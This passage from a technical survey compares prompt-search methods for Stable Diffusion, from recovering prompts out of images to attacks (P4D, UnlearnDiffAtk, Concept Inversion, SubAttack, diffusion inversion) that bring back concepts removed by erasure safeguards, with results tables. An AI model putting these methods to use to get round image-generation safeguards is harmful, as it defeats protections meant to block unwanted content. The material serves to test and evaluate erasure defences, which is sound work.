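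The same prompt and reference image always get the same CLIP similarity score, while the generated picture changes with the random noise the denoiser starts from. Williams and colleagues give this stability as another reason researchers use CLIP as a stand-in for the full model.

The price is that the search never finds out what the denoiser would draw.

### Recovering prompts from pictures

Wen and colleagues tested the loss by trying to recover prompts from images. They took 100 images from each of four datasets: LAION (images from the web), MS COCO (everyday photographs), Celeb-A (portraits of celebrities) and Lexica.art (AI-generated paintings). For each image, PEZ searched for an eight-token prompt over 3,000 steps. Stable Diffusion 2 then generated new images from that prompt.

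The researchers judged the results by measuring the cosine similarity between the new pictures and the original, using a larger CLIP model that had played no part in the search. If they had used the same model for both, a prompt could have scored well because of quirks in that model.

Their main comparison was with CLIP Interrogator, which starts with a caption from an image-captioning model and adds phrases from a bank of about 106,000 artist names and prompt fragments until the prompt reaches CLIP's length limit.

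| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 32 | 0.694 | 0.663 | 0.540 | 0.730 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 16 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.491 | 0.671 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |

PEZ nearly matched the full tool on LAION and MS COCO with about a tenth of the tokens. It was clearly behind on Lexica.art, where the phrase bank contains most of the words people had used to make the paintings. It was ahead on Celeb-A, and Wen and colleagues point out that the bank has few words for real faces.

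The last row makes PEZ look somewhat better than it is, because a limit of eight tokens may cut off even the caption that CLIP Interrogator starts from. In the tests by Williams and colleagues, captions from a similar captioning model averaged 10.6 tokens. The table supports the narrower claim that gradient search fits more of a picture's content into a very short prompt.

As Wen and colleagues allowed longer prompts, the loss kept falling, but the generated images didn't keep getting closer to the originals, and about 16 tokens worked best. More tokens give the search more ways to match incidental features of one reference vector, and these features need not affect the images Stable Diffusion generates. Williams and colleagues tried prompts of eight or more tokens and found no significant effect of length on any of their measures.

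### Steering an ordinary prompt towards a different object

Recovering a prompt is relatively easy because the search can choose every token. Zhang, Wang and Liu tried a harder task, making Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw one thing from an ordinary sentence about another. They used 100 sentences in the style of "An orange is rolling off the kitchen counter" and ten target objects, including a rooster, a pizza, a tractor and a panda. They used the same model to generate ten reference images of each target from the prompt "a photo of" plus the object's name.

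The search changed each sentence in one of two ways. Word substitution kept the nouns and replaced the verbs, prepositions, adjectives and adverbs, while suffix addition appended five tokens to the unchanged sentence. In both cases, the researchers barred the search from using the ten words closest in meaning to the target. They then generated ten images from each of the 1,000 combinations of sentence and target.

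The table gives two success rates. One is the share of combinations for which at least one of the ten images showed the target, and the other is the share of all images that showed it.

| Method | Substitution: at least one in ten | Substitution: all images | Suffix: at least one in ten | Suffix: all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATM | 2.2% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| RIATIG | 4.6% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
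| Zhang, Wang and Liu | 44.8% | 25.7% | 35.1% | 17.9% |

The unchanged sentences produced the target in 0.3% of cases.

The gap between the two rates shows that the successes are concentrated in some of the prompts. If every image had an independent 25.7% chance of showing the target, about 95% of the combinations would have produced it at least once in ten tries, but only 44.8% did. Prompts that worked at least once produced the target in 57% of their images on average, while more than half of all prompts never produced it in ten tries.

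Neither baseline is strong. RIATIG is a genetic algorithm and uses no gradients. ATM uses gradients but was designed to spoil an image in any way, not to produce a chosen object. When Zhang, Wang and Liu gave ATM their own loss, its five-token suffixes reached an average similarity of only 0.202 to the reference images, compared with 0.318 for their search. The search method therefore made a large difference even with the same loss.

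The search also benefited from a list of only ten barred words. The tokens it found included the Spanish word for chicken, the name of a fighter aircraft and part of a tractor manufacturer's name. Anyone who knew these words would guess the target at once. Part of the success rate is therefore due to closely related words that were left off the list.

Zhang, Wang and Liu then examined which prompts succeed. They used CLIP's text encoder to classify each finished prompt, and compared the prompts it assigned to the target category with the whole set. The figures are again the share of prompts with at least one success in ten images.

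| Added tokens | All prompts | Prompts that CLIP assigned to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 70.3% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 74.3% |
| Mean | 21.8% | 66.9% |

A prompt that matches the target in CLIP's space is three times as likely to work as an average one. With five tokens, matching prompts can make up at most 47% of the total, because a larger share succeeding at 74.3% would push the overall success rate above 35.1%. So at least half of the searches ended with a prompt that CLIP didn't assign to the target, and for those prompts the problem arose before denoising began. About a third of the matching prompts also failed. In those cases, the generated image matched the target less well than the loss had indicated.

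Zhang, Wang and Liu tried to turn a picture into an animation, a sketch, an oil painting or a watercolour without losing the original object. They added a penalty to the search for changing the entries of the text vector that seemed to encode that object. They found these entries by swapping the object's name for others and noting which entries changed.

With five added tokens and no penalty, at least one image in ten had the new style in 66.5% of cases, and 71.4% of the images kept the object. Adding the penalty raised the share of images that kept the object to 87.8% but lowered the success rate for style to 28.3%. Unchanged prompts had a style success rate of 17.5% by chance, so the penalty removed most of the effect on style.

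The researchers also examined the denoiser's cross-attention weights in the first block of the first denoising step, using the successful prompts with one added token. They could already recognise the target's outline in 83.6% of cases, which suggests that the text features determine the subject very early. They examined only the successes, so we can't tell from this figure how often failed prompts start out the same way.

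All the success rates in these experiments come from a CLIP model that classified the finished images, so a prompt couldn't succeed on text similarity alone. But the classifier may share mistakes with the loss, which uses the same type of model. An unrelated object detector would have been a better check.

### What the score measures

Even the successful search by Zhang, Wang and Liu reached an average similarity of only 0.318 out of a possible 1, because of a feature of CLIP called the modality gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) encoded 5,000 photographs and their captions and found that the image and text vectors occupy completely separate regions. The centres of these regions were 0.82 apart, in a space where every vector has length 1.

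Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the encoders' state before training. A deep network with random weights squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, and each random start produces a different cone. When an untrained network encoded pairs of different images, the two vectors in a pair had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. CLIP has two encoders, so it starts with two cones, and training keeps them a certain distance apart.

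The training loss helps explain why they never merge. CLIP learns to pick the right image for each caption by comparing similarities, after dividing them by a temperature that ended up at 0.01. Suppose that a caption has a similarity of 0.30 to its own image and 0.15 to each of the other 32,767 images in the batch. The right image then gets $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, times the weight of each other image, and the model gives it a probability of 99%. Raising 0.30 towards 1 would therefore reduce the loss very little. Adding the same amount to every similarity would not change the loss at all.

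Other researchers dispute parts of this account. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that the gap appears even if training starts without one, and that only a few of the vector's dimensions produce it. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and concludes that a mechanistic explanation is still missing. Moving the two regions together may not solve the problem. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that the distance between the centres accounts for most, but not all, of the mismatch, and that most attempts to remove the gap have made the vectors worse at matching texts with images.

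Because of the gap, a similarity of 0.3 can be very good between a text and an image but would be poor between two images, so PEZ's 0.697 on LAION can't be compared directly with the 0.318 above. Similarity thresholds may not transfer between CLIP models either, since *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that the size of the gap varies with encoder size.

A search can also raise its score without getting closer to the target. Let $m$ be the average of all image vectors. The similarity between a prompt and a reference image then splits into two parts:

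$$f(P') \cdot g(x) = f(P') \cdot m + f(P') \cdot \left[g(x) - m\right]$$

The term with $m$ alone is the same for every image, so only the other term depends on the rooster. Suppose one prompt scores 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.27 and another scores 0.22 + 0.07 = 0.29, with the rooster term second in each sum. The search would keep the second prompt, although it is less specific to roosters. To check for this problem, one can measure the prompt's similarity to a set of unrelated images and subtract the average from its score.

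Williams and colleagues tested whether a higher score leads to a picture closer to the reference. They took 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, generated ten images from each with version 2.1, and used several methods to recover a prompt from each image. Every method that optimised CLIP similarity found prompts that scored higher than the ones that had produced the images.

Comparing the generated images gave a different result. On FID, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images where lower is better, the original prompts scored 209.8, PRISM 262.0, an ordinary captioning model 270.1 and PEZ 280.4. PRISM does use the finished picture, since its vision-language model writes prompts and revises them after comparing the generated images with the reference. Williams and colleagues conclude that CLIP similarity is a poor proxy for this task.

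That verdict on the score is fair, but PEZ did about as well as the captioning model on a related measure, KID (0.0482 against 0.0489, where 0 is ideal). The stronger evidence against the score is that GCG, which swaps tokens directly, reached a higher CLIP similarity than PEZ but produced pictures further from the originals.

The rooster experiments show a similar reversal, with suffix addition reaching a higher similarity than word substitution (0.318 against 0.282) but succeeding less often (35.1% against 44.8%). CLIP's left-to-right processing may explain this. Tokens added at the end can change the end-marker feature, and therefore the similarity score, but they don't change the features of the original words. The denoiser also uses those features, which still describe the original scene. Replacing a word early in the sentence changes the features of everything after it.

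### Image references and text references

The reference can also be a text, such as "a photo of a rooster". Both vectors then come from the same encoder, so there is no modality gap between them. Wen and colleagues used this version to shorten prompts. They replaced the image vector in the loss with the text vector of a long prompt and searched for a shorter prompt that matched it. Even three or four tokens could produce pictures with much the same content.

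A text reference has a drawback when only the object matters. Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 100 sentence templates, filled each with "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person", and plotted the 400 resulting text vectors. The subjects were mixed together, and sentences from the same template could lie close to each other even when their subjects differed. The vectors of images generated from these prompts, however, clustered by subject. A text vector evidently encodes much of the phrasing, so a search that copies it may work towards matching "a photo of" instead of the rooster.

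Yang and colleagues combined both kinds of reference in one objective, which their search maximises:

$$\cos(v, v_{\text{image}}) + \lambda\,\cos(v, v_{\text{text}})$$

Here $v$ is the text vector of the whole prompt, $v_{\text{image}}$ comes from one reference image, $v_{\text{text}}$ comes from "a photo of" plus the target's name, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the text reference. The tests used five kinds of object (car, dog, person, bird and knife), with each as the original and each of the others as its target. The search added four tokens to a short prompt such as "a photo of car". An attempt counted as a success only if an object detector found the target in the picture and didn't find the original.

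With the text weight $\lambda$ at 0.1, the search succeeded in 81.8% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 86.4% on version 2.1. The researchers also varied $\lambda$ from 0 (image reference only) to 1 on version 1.4. Very small weights made little difference, but success rose as $\lambda$ approached 0.1 and fell quickly beyond that. The researchers take this as evidence that the image reference matters more than the text, but that a little text helps.

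The first half of that conclusion needs some care, because a weight of 0.1 doesn't mean the text contributes a tenth as much. The similarity between two texts can be close to 1, while the similarity between a text and an image is rarely far above 0.3. The text term can therefore increase more and could dominate the sum even at a modest weight. The test also stopped at equal weights and didn't include a search with text alone. Yang and colleagues compared their method with two others that use only text references, which succeeded in 14.2% and 43.2% of images on version 1.4. But those methods also search differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reference.

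Yang and colleagues report much higher success rates than Zhang, Wang and Liu, who succeeded in 17.9% of all images with five added tokens, but the tasks differ too much to rank the methods. A four-token suffix makes up half the prompt when added to "a photo of car", whereas five tokens added to a full sentence have to outweigh more words. Yang and colleagues also started each search from the permitted token closest to the target. With random starting tokens, the target appeared in 82.0% of images instead of 87.2%.

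One of the researchers' examples shows why the loss has to score the whole prompt. The search found four tokens that made the model draw a bird instead of a car. When they added any one of the four alone, the model still drew a car.

These experiments also show how small a meaningful difference in CLIP similarity can be. Yang and colleagues measured the similarity between each generated image and the text "a photo of" plus the target. On version 1.4, the average was 0.200 for unchanged prompts, which never succeeded, and 0.265 for their own method, which succeeded 81.8% of the time. The strongest competitor averaged 0.244 and succeeded about half as often as their method.

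### Using similarity to choose among candidates

Cosine similarity can also be used to choose among the prompts that a search has visited. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes two such scores. CLIP-T is the similarity between the recovered prompt and the target image, and CLIP-I is the similarity between the generated image and the target image.

CLIP-T is the natural training loss because it takes little compute and its gradient only has to pass through the text encoder. CLIP-I requires a finished image, so using it as a loss would bring back all of the denoiser's computation. *EDITOR* does this computation to optimise the distance between the generated image and the target. When CLIP-I is used only to select prompts, it needs no gradient and can be computed occasionally. Chin and colleagues, whose training loss compares noise predictions, test the current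 prompt every 50 steps, or 60 times over 3,000 steps, and keep the one whose image is most similar to the original.

The rule for choosing which prompt to keep matters especially for PEZ. Williams and colleagues observed that its prompts vary widely in quality from step to step, with occasional sharp peaks. They kept the prompt with the highest CLIP-T, so any prompt that exploited weaknesses in the training loss had a good chance of being selected. CLIP-I compares two image vectors, which removes the modality gap and takes the denoiser's behaviour into account.

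Similarity to a reference image can be high because two pictures share a background or style, even if only one contains a rooster. The random starting noise also affects the picture, and *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* argues that recovering the prompt without the noise is not enough to reproduce an image reliably. A search that keeps the best of 60 pictures will sometimes keep a mediocre prompt that happened to get favourable noise. The winning prompt's score therefore overestimates how well it works. An evaluator should generate images from new noise and have a different model, such as an object detector, look for the target.

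## Matching the denoiser's predictions to test erased models

Concept erasure usually changes the denoiser but not the text encoder, so each prompt keeps its CLIP score even though the resulting images change. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a photo of a church, and an image classifier recognised a church in 79.6% of the results. After the model was treated with Erased Stable Diffusion, the figure for the same prompt fell to 0.8%.

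A search that follows CLIP similarity can't detect this difference, because it computes the same scores and gradients for both models. From the same random start, it finds the same prompt for both. A test of an erased model therefore needs a loss that involves the denoiser. Both methods below use the denoiser's noise predictions, and each prediction takes only one pass through the network.

### Copying the original model's predictions

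Prompting4Debugging, or P4D, is the method of Chin and colleagues, and it uses the original model as a guide. The original model first draws a church from an ordinary prompt. The search converts this picture into a latent and adds random noise to it, as if the diffusion process had reached some step $t$. Both denoisers then predict the noise in that same latent, the original with the ordinary prompt and the erased model with the candidate prompt. The loss is the squared difference between the two predictions:

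$$L_{\text{P4D}} = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c')\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta^*$ for the erased model's weights, $c$ for the text features of the ordinary prompt and $c'$ for those of the candidate prompt. The search keeps both sets of weights fixed and changes only the candidate, using the PEZ update.

Chin and colleagues justify the loss informally, arguing that two denoisers that make the same prediction from the same latent should end up with similar pictures. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, derive it from a more general requirement, that the erased model should be as likely as the original to pass through the whole sequence of latents that leads to the church. Each denoising step draws the next latent from a normal distribution,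 and the predicted noise sets the centre of that distribution. When two normal distributions have the same spread, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart distributions are, is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. Adding up the steps therefore gives a weighted sum of squared differences between noise predictions. P4D is the special case that samples one step at a time.

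The method needs the weights of both the original and erased models. Hsu and colleagues add that the two denoisers must have similar designs, since otherwise their predictions aren't comparable, and that estimating the loss reliably may take many noise samples. Developers who test their own erased model will have the original. Most outsiders will too if the developer started from a public model such as Stable Diffusion.

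### Denoising a reference image

UnlearnDiffAtk, by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, does without the original model. It takes a picture of a church, adds known noise to its latent, and measures how badly the erased denoiser predicts that noise when given the candidate prompt:

$$E(c') = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c')\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The loss averages over diffusion steps and noise samples. Developers use the same loss to train a denoiser, but here the weights stay fixed and the prompt changes.

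The justification comes from the diffusion classifier, a way of using an image generator to label pictures. Suppose that a picture $x$ could have come from any of several prompts, all equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that it came from $c'$:

$$p(c' \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c')}{p(x \mid c') + \sum_j p(x \mid c_j)}$$

The sum runs over the competing prompts $c_j$. A diffusion model doesn't report $p(x \mid c)$ directly, but a prompt that helps the denoiser predict the noise in a picture also makes that picture more likely, and the diffusion classifier uses the approximation $p(x \mid c) \propto e^{-E(c)}$. Substituting it gives

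$$p(c' \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(c')}}{e^{-E(c')} + S}, \qquad S = \sum_j e^{-E(c_j)}$$

The candidate prompt has no effect on $S$, so the probability rises whenever $E(c')$ falls. The search can therefore minimise $E(c')$ without evaluating the competitors. Suppose two competing prompts have errors of 1.0 and 1.5. A candidate with an error of 2.0 has a probability of 19%, and lowering its error to 1.0 raises that to 38%.

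Zhang, Jia and colleagues derive the same loss in more steps. They replace each term with an upper bound that separates the candidate from its competitors, and argue that this introduces no approximation if there are only two classes. The formula above shows that this is true for any number of classes, as long as the competitors stay fixed. The only approximation is the step from denoising error to likelihood.

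P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk can select different prompts. Suppose the true noise at one place in the latent is 0.25 and the original model, given its ordinary prompt, predicts 0.30. The erased model predicts 0.29 with candidate A and 0.26 with candidate B. P4D selects A because its squared difference from the original model's prediction is 0.0001, compared with 0.0016 for B. UnlearnDiffAtk selects B because it is closer to the true noise. P4D therefore also reproduces the original model's errors, while UnlearnDiffAtk depends on the choice of reference picture.

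The choice of model for the reference pictures seems to matter little. Zhang, Jia and colleagues normally took them from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model from which the erased models were made. When they used pictures from version 2.1 instead, the success rate stayed at 60% for churches and rose from 32% to 34% for Van Gogh's style.

### Results on early erased models

For objects and styles, UnlearnDiffAtk places three optimised tokens in front of an ordinary prompt and adjusts them over 40 iterations. The researchers used 50 prompts for each concept and started the denoiser from the same random noise with and without the added tokens. An image classifier then classified the pictures. For painting styles, it chose among 129 styles, so the researchers counted both its top prediction and its top three. The table shows the results for concepts that Erased Stable Diffusion had removed from Stable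 Diffusion 1.4.

| Erased concept | Ordinary prompt | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% |
| Van Gogh's style, top guess | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Van Gogh's style, top three | 16% | 78% | 76% |

The attack figures include prompts that already worked unchanged, so the search accounts for 46 of the 60 percentage points for churches. With 50 prompts, each prompt makes up two percentage points, so UnlearnDiffAtk beat P4D by one to four prompts in each of the first five rows and lost by one in the last. It has a clearer advantage in speed. On one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card, it took about 31 minutes per object prompt, compared with 44 for P4D, and 39 minutes per style prompt, compared with 51.

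Both are much slower than a search by CLIP similarity. Testing 50 prompts for a single object takes UnlearnDiffAtk about 26 hours.

Erased Stable Diffusion was the most robust of the methods tested. With Forget-Me-Not, which suppresses the denoiser's attention to the concept's name, 52% of the ordinary church prompts still produced churches, as did 96% of the optimised ones. For parachutes, optimisation raised the success rate from 46% to 100%.

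Some of this success is possible without optimisation. In a control on one of the harmful categories, Zhang, Jia and colleagues added random text to the prompts, allowing up to 40 tries. Success rose from 20% to 58%, compared with 76% for UnlearnDiffAtk. They ran this control only for that category, so it is unknown how much luck contributed for churches and parachutes.

### Recovering concepts with a soft prompt

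Pham and colleagues minimised the same denoising error with a soft prompt. Their method, Concept Inversion, adapts textual inversion, which adds one new vector to the embedding table and optimises it until the model reproduces a set of example pictures. They optimised the vector for 1,000 steps, using 30 pictures of each object, and kept the erased model's weights frozen. They then replaced the object's name with the new vector and generated 500 images.

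Each cell gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the object, first with the object's name and then with the learned vector.

| Safeguard | Church | Parachute | Golf ball | Mean of ten objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.8% → 87.4% | 0.0% → 94.2% | 0.0% → 28.6% | 0.2% → 60.1% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 10.0% → 82.2% | 1.6% → 94.2% | 0.2% → 18.6% | 2.9% → 59.4% |
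| Ablating Concepts | 0.4% → 72.6% | 0.0% → 92.4% | 0.0% → 28.4% | 0.0% → 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.0% → 93.4% | 22.6% → 74.4% | 3.9% → 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 56.2% → 65.6% | 22.6% → 78.6% | 3.0% → 49.0% | 10.6% → 40.3% |
| Negative prompt | 25.4% → 78.4% | 32.8% → 77.2% | 45.2% → 88.4% | 28.6% → 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 20.6% → 72.0% | 52.8% → 95.8% | 60.2% → 98.8% | 23.0% → 79.5% |

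The unaltered model averaged 77.9%. The learned vector for churches scored higher on Erased Stable Diffusion than the word "church" did on the original model. Painting styles also returned. When 50 people rated how well a picture matched an artist's style on a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

The last two safeguards in the table work by altering guidance. Plain textual inversion failed against them, so the researchers included the altered guidance in the loss. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion resisted the attack best, but it could change the whole content of a picture.

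The model erased with Forget-Me-Not never produced a church in these tests, although Zhang, Jia and colleagues got one from 52% of ordinary prompts under a method of the same name. The method's developers had published no training settings for objects, so Pham and colleagues chose their own by training until the erasure seemed to work. Models erased with the same method can therefore differ in how strongly it was applied. Pham and colleagues also caution that the few models that resisted them could produce poor images even for prompts unrelated to the erased concept. A failed recovery may only mean that the erasure damaged the model.

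### Tests of newer erasure methods

Researchers repeated these tests in 2025 and 2026 with more prompts and newer erasure methods, though still mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran UnlearnDiffAtk on 900 combinations of prompt and starting noise per concept. Against Erased Stable Diffusion, the attack raised the success rate from 9% to 52% for churches and from 6% to 41% for Van Gogh's style, fairly close to the earlier figures.

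Two studies disagree on how well the attack works against Forget-Me-Not. Chen and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate for churches from 52% to 35%, whereas Zhang, Jia and colleagues had reported 96%. Part of the gap may come from how successes are counted. The earlier study counts a prompt as a success if it worked before the attack, so its rate can't fall below the starting level, even though a search can evidently make a working prompt fail.

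*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compared seven erasure methods on ten objects and three painting styles. The unaltered model drew a recognisable example of the concept about 78% of the time. The table shows how often the erased models did so under different tests, and how well they still drew unrelated things.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | Finishing the original's picture | Unrelated concepts |
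|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion (cross-attention) | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion (other layers) | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
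| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

RECE repeatedly finds embeddings that bring the erased concept back and edits the weights to block them. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains the model against them. The task-vector method first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then shifts the original model's weights in the direction opposite to that change. Gradient ascent trains the model to be worse at drawing the concept.

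The results for RECE show why a single test is not enough. RECE appeared to have almost eliminated the concept when tested with UnlearnDiffAtk, but one soft vector recovered it in more than half of the images. In another test, the unaltered model performs the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model does the rest. STEREO resisted both prompt searches, but it completed the concept 21% of the time in this third test.

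Lu and colleagues also tried adding extra random noise after every denoising step, without optimising anything. Erased Stable Diffusion then produced the erased concept in about 30% of images. The noise sometimes brought back concepts, including a church, that both UnlearnDiffAtk and textual inversion had failed to recover from STEREO and gradient-ascent models. The rates describe the best of several attempts, because the researchers kept the image that CLIP rated closest to the target.

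The methods that best resisted optimised prompts, apart from RECE against hard prompts, also reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated concepts the most. That accuracy was 52% to 60% for the last three methods in the table and at least 70% for the others. For those three, a low recovery rate could therefore mean either that the erasure worked or that the model had become worse at drawing in general.

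### Hidden, or rebuilt from related content

Pham and colleagues concluded that the concepts were still in the models and that erasure had only cut their connection to the usual words, acting more like a filter on the input. But a recovered church doesn't prove this by itself. The search might have supplied the missing information from its reference pictures, or assembled a church from towers, altars and other things that nobody tried to erase.

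How much information a search can supply depends on what it optimises. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 49,408 can carry at most 47 bits, far too few to describe what a church looks like. UnlearnDiffAtk must therefore get nearly all the information from the model and the original prompt, which usually still names the object. A soft vector has 768 numbers and can carry much more, but the same vector has to work for hundreds of different starting noises, so it can't just store one picture.

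Pham and colleagues tested whether textual inversion could produce something the model had never learned. They compared four film characters, two with many duplicate images in Stable Diffusion's training data and two with few or no images there. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without any zeros. Textual inversion worked much worse for the characters with few or no training images and for the zeros left out of training. This is good evidence against the idea that the search supplies the whole concept. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the search rebuilds an erased concept from related ones, because a model that has never seen a zero has little to build one from, whereas a Stable Diffusion model with churches erased still has chapels and cathedrals.

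The design of some erasure methods also suggests that the model can still draw the erased concept. Unified Concept Editing and one version of Erased Stable Diffusion change only the cross-attention layers, where text enters the denoiser. In the table from Lu and colleagues, these two methods were the easiest to reverse by textual inversion. Lu and colleagues call this kind of erasure avoidance, and use destruction for erasure that makes the concept unlikely whatever the prompt.

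To tell whether erasure had destroyed a concept or only made the model avoid it, they looked at what the model draws instead. If erasure destroys the concept but leaves guidance intact, the model should settle on a similar object that it can still draw. As they strengthened the erasure, models erased with gradient ascent or the task-vector method tended to converge on one replacement, while those erased with Erased Stable Diffusion drew more varied pictures. The researchers acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent replacement too.

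Chen and colleagues examined which related content a recovery draws on. Their attack, SubAttack, also optimises a soft vector but requires it to be a weighted sum of existing token embeddings:

$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

The largest weights show which words the vector resembles. In a model from which Erased Stable Diffusion had removed garbage trucks, these words included "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill". For churches, they included activities that take place in a church and biblical names. After finding one vector, the method removes its direction from every token embedding and searches again, until it has five vectors. With these, it recovered churches in 91% of cases, compared with 52% for UnlearnDiffAtk.

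These word lists fit the rebuilding account well. Chen and colleagues, however, stress that the vectors also produced the concept more than 80% of the time on the original Stable Diffusion, and conclude that the erased models inherited these associations. Pham and colleagues had also found that their vectors worked on the original model, and took this as further evidence that erasure only remaps a concept. But a vector that described a church by its parts should work on the original model too. The result does show that the search didn't just exploit a quirk of the erased model.

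The distinction may be less sharp than it sounds, because a concept in these models has no single location. *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* (2024) brings back an erased zebra by exploiting the way diffusion models combine concepts. It presents this as proof that the information was still there, but the same result could equally be called rebuilding. *SuMa* (2025), which proposes an erasure method, ran textual inversion repeatedly and removed each vector it found. For every concept, the first four vectors carried substantial information. By the fifth, Van Gogh's style and golf balls had apparently gone, while some other concepts remained but shared features with earlier vectors. Removing the space spanned by the first three vectors was enough to disable the later ones. The number of independent vectors for a concept therefore seems to be small,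 which would be surprising if a search could rebuild the concept from whatever else the model had learned.

Another group of tests uses no text. Diffusion inversion runs the denoising process backwards, from a picture to the starting noise that would produce it. If an erased model can regenerate a church from that noise and an empty prompt, it seems to have kept the ability to draw one.

But the starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 numbers, as many as the latent of the finished picture, so it can store the picture itself. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024), the researchers cut a picture of a church into patches, shuffled them, and inverted the shuffled picture on a model from which churches had been erased. They then put the patches of the reconstruction back in order. Its CLIP similarity to the word "church" fell by only 10%, although a classifier no longer recognised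 a church in it. The researchers concede that inversion may seem too powerful for testing erased models, but point out that the noise for the shuffled picture was less probable and the reconstruction less exact.

In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem, which is that inversion could reconstruct recognisable features of a target picture even when the denoiser's weights were random. Ordinary noising raises the sum of the latents' squared entries to about 16,384, with a standard deviation of about 181, but with the random network the sum ended far lower. A final value of 8,000, for example, would be 46 standard deviations too low. *TINA+* therefore penalises any path whose sum falls far below the expected value. The paper reports that this suppresses false recoveries from random networks, while erased concepts still come back across twelve erasure methods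 and several model designs, even where attacks through text largely fail.

This weakens the claim that current erasure removes what a denoiser has learned about an object's appearance. But the check covers only the overall size of the latent, which Xiang and colleagues describe as a weak criterion, and noise of the right size can still contain a hidden picture. A random network is also an easy control, because it has learned nothing about any object. A better control would be a model trained on images that include other buildings but no churches, which would show how much of a church can be rebuilt from related content.

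The evidence suggests that methods that edit only cross-attention leave the concept hidden in the model. It is unclear how much of the concept remains after gradient ascent or STEREO. Lu and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on what a perfect erasure should do, for instance whether removing Van Gogh's style should also affect Edvard Munch's. If a developer also wants to prevent the concept from being rebuilt, the erasure has to affect related concepts, which people may still want to draw.

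## Soft prompts, projected search and discrete search compared

The attacks on erased models used both soft and hard prompts, and the soft ones seemed stronger. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, textual inversion recovered erased concepts more often than UnlearnDiffAtk's hard prompts did for five of the seven erasure methods. However, projection onto tokens does not always reduce performance. When Wen and colleagues and Chin and colleagues compared soft prompts with projected ones directly, the soft prompts usually did worse.

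The third approach, discrete search, uses only tokens from the vocabulary at every step. It starts with a hard prompt, swaps tokens, and keeps the swaps that help.

### Swaps suggested by a gradient

Trying every possible swap would take too long. A prompt of eight tokens has about 395,000 single-token replacements, and each would need its own pass through the model. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2018 to attack text classifiers, uses the gradient to estimate all of them at once:

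$$\Delta L \approx (E_v - E_{x_i}) \cdot g_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the token currently at position $i$, $v$ is a possible replacement, $E_v$ and $E_{x_i}$ are their token embeddings, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. One backward pass gives $g_i$ for every position, so ranking the swaps takes only some extra multiplication.

The ranking can be wrong. In the earlier two-dimensional example, B and C get almost the same score from the gradient at token A, although switching to B lowers the loss and switching to C raises it. Running the model on both would show which is better.

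AutoPrompt (2020) therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens for each position, then runs the model on every candidate. Wen and colleagues also tried taking the top-ranked token without testing it, which avoids the extra passes. This was less accurate on film reviews than AutoPrompt-SGD, which projects after every step.

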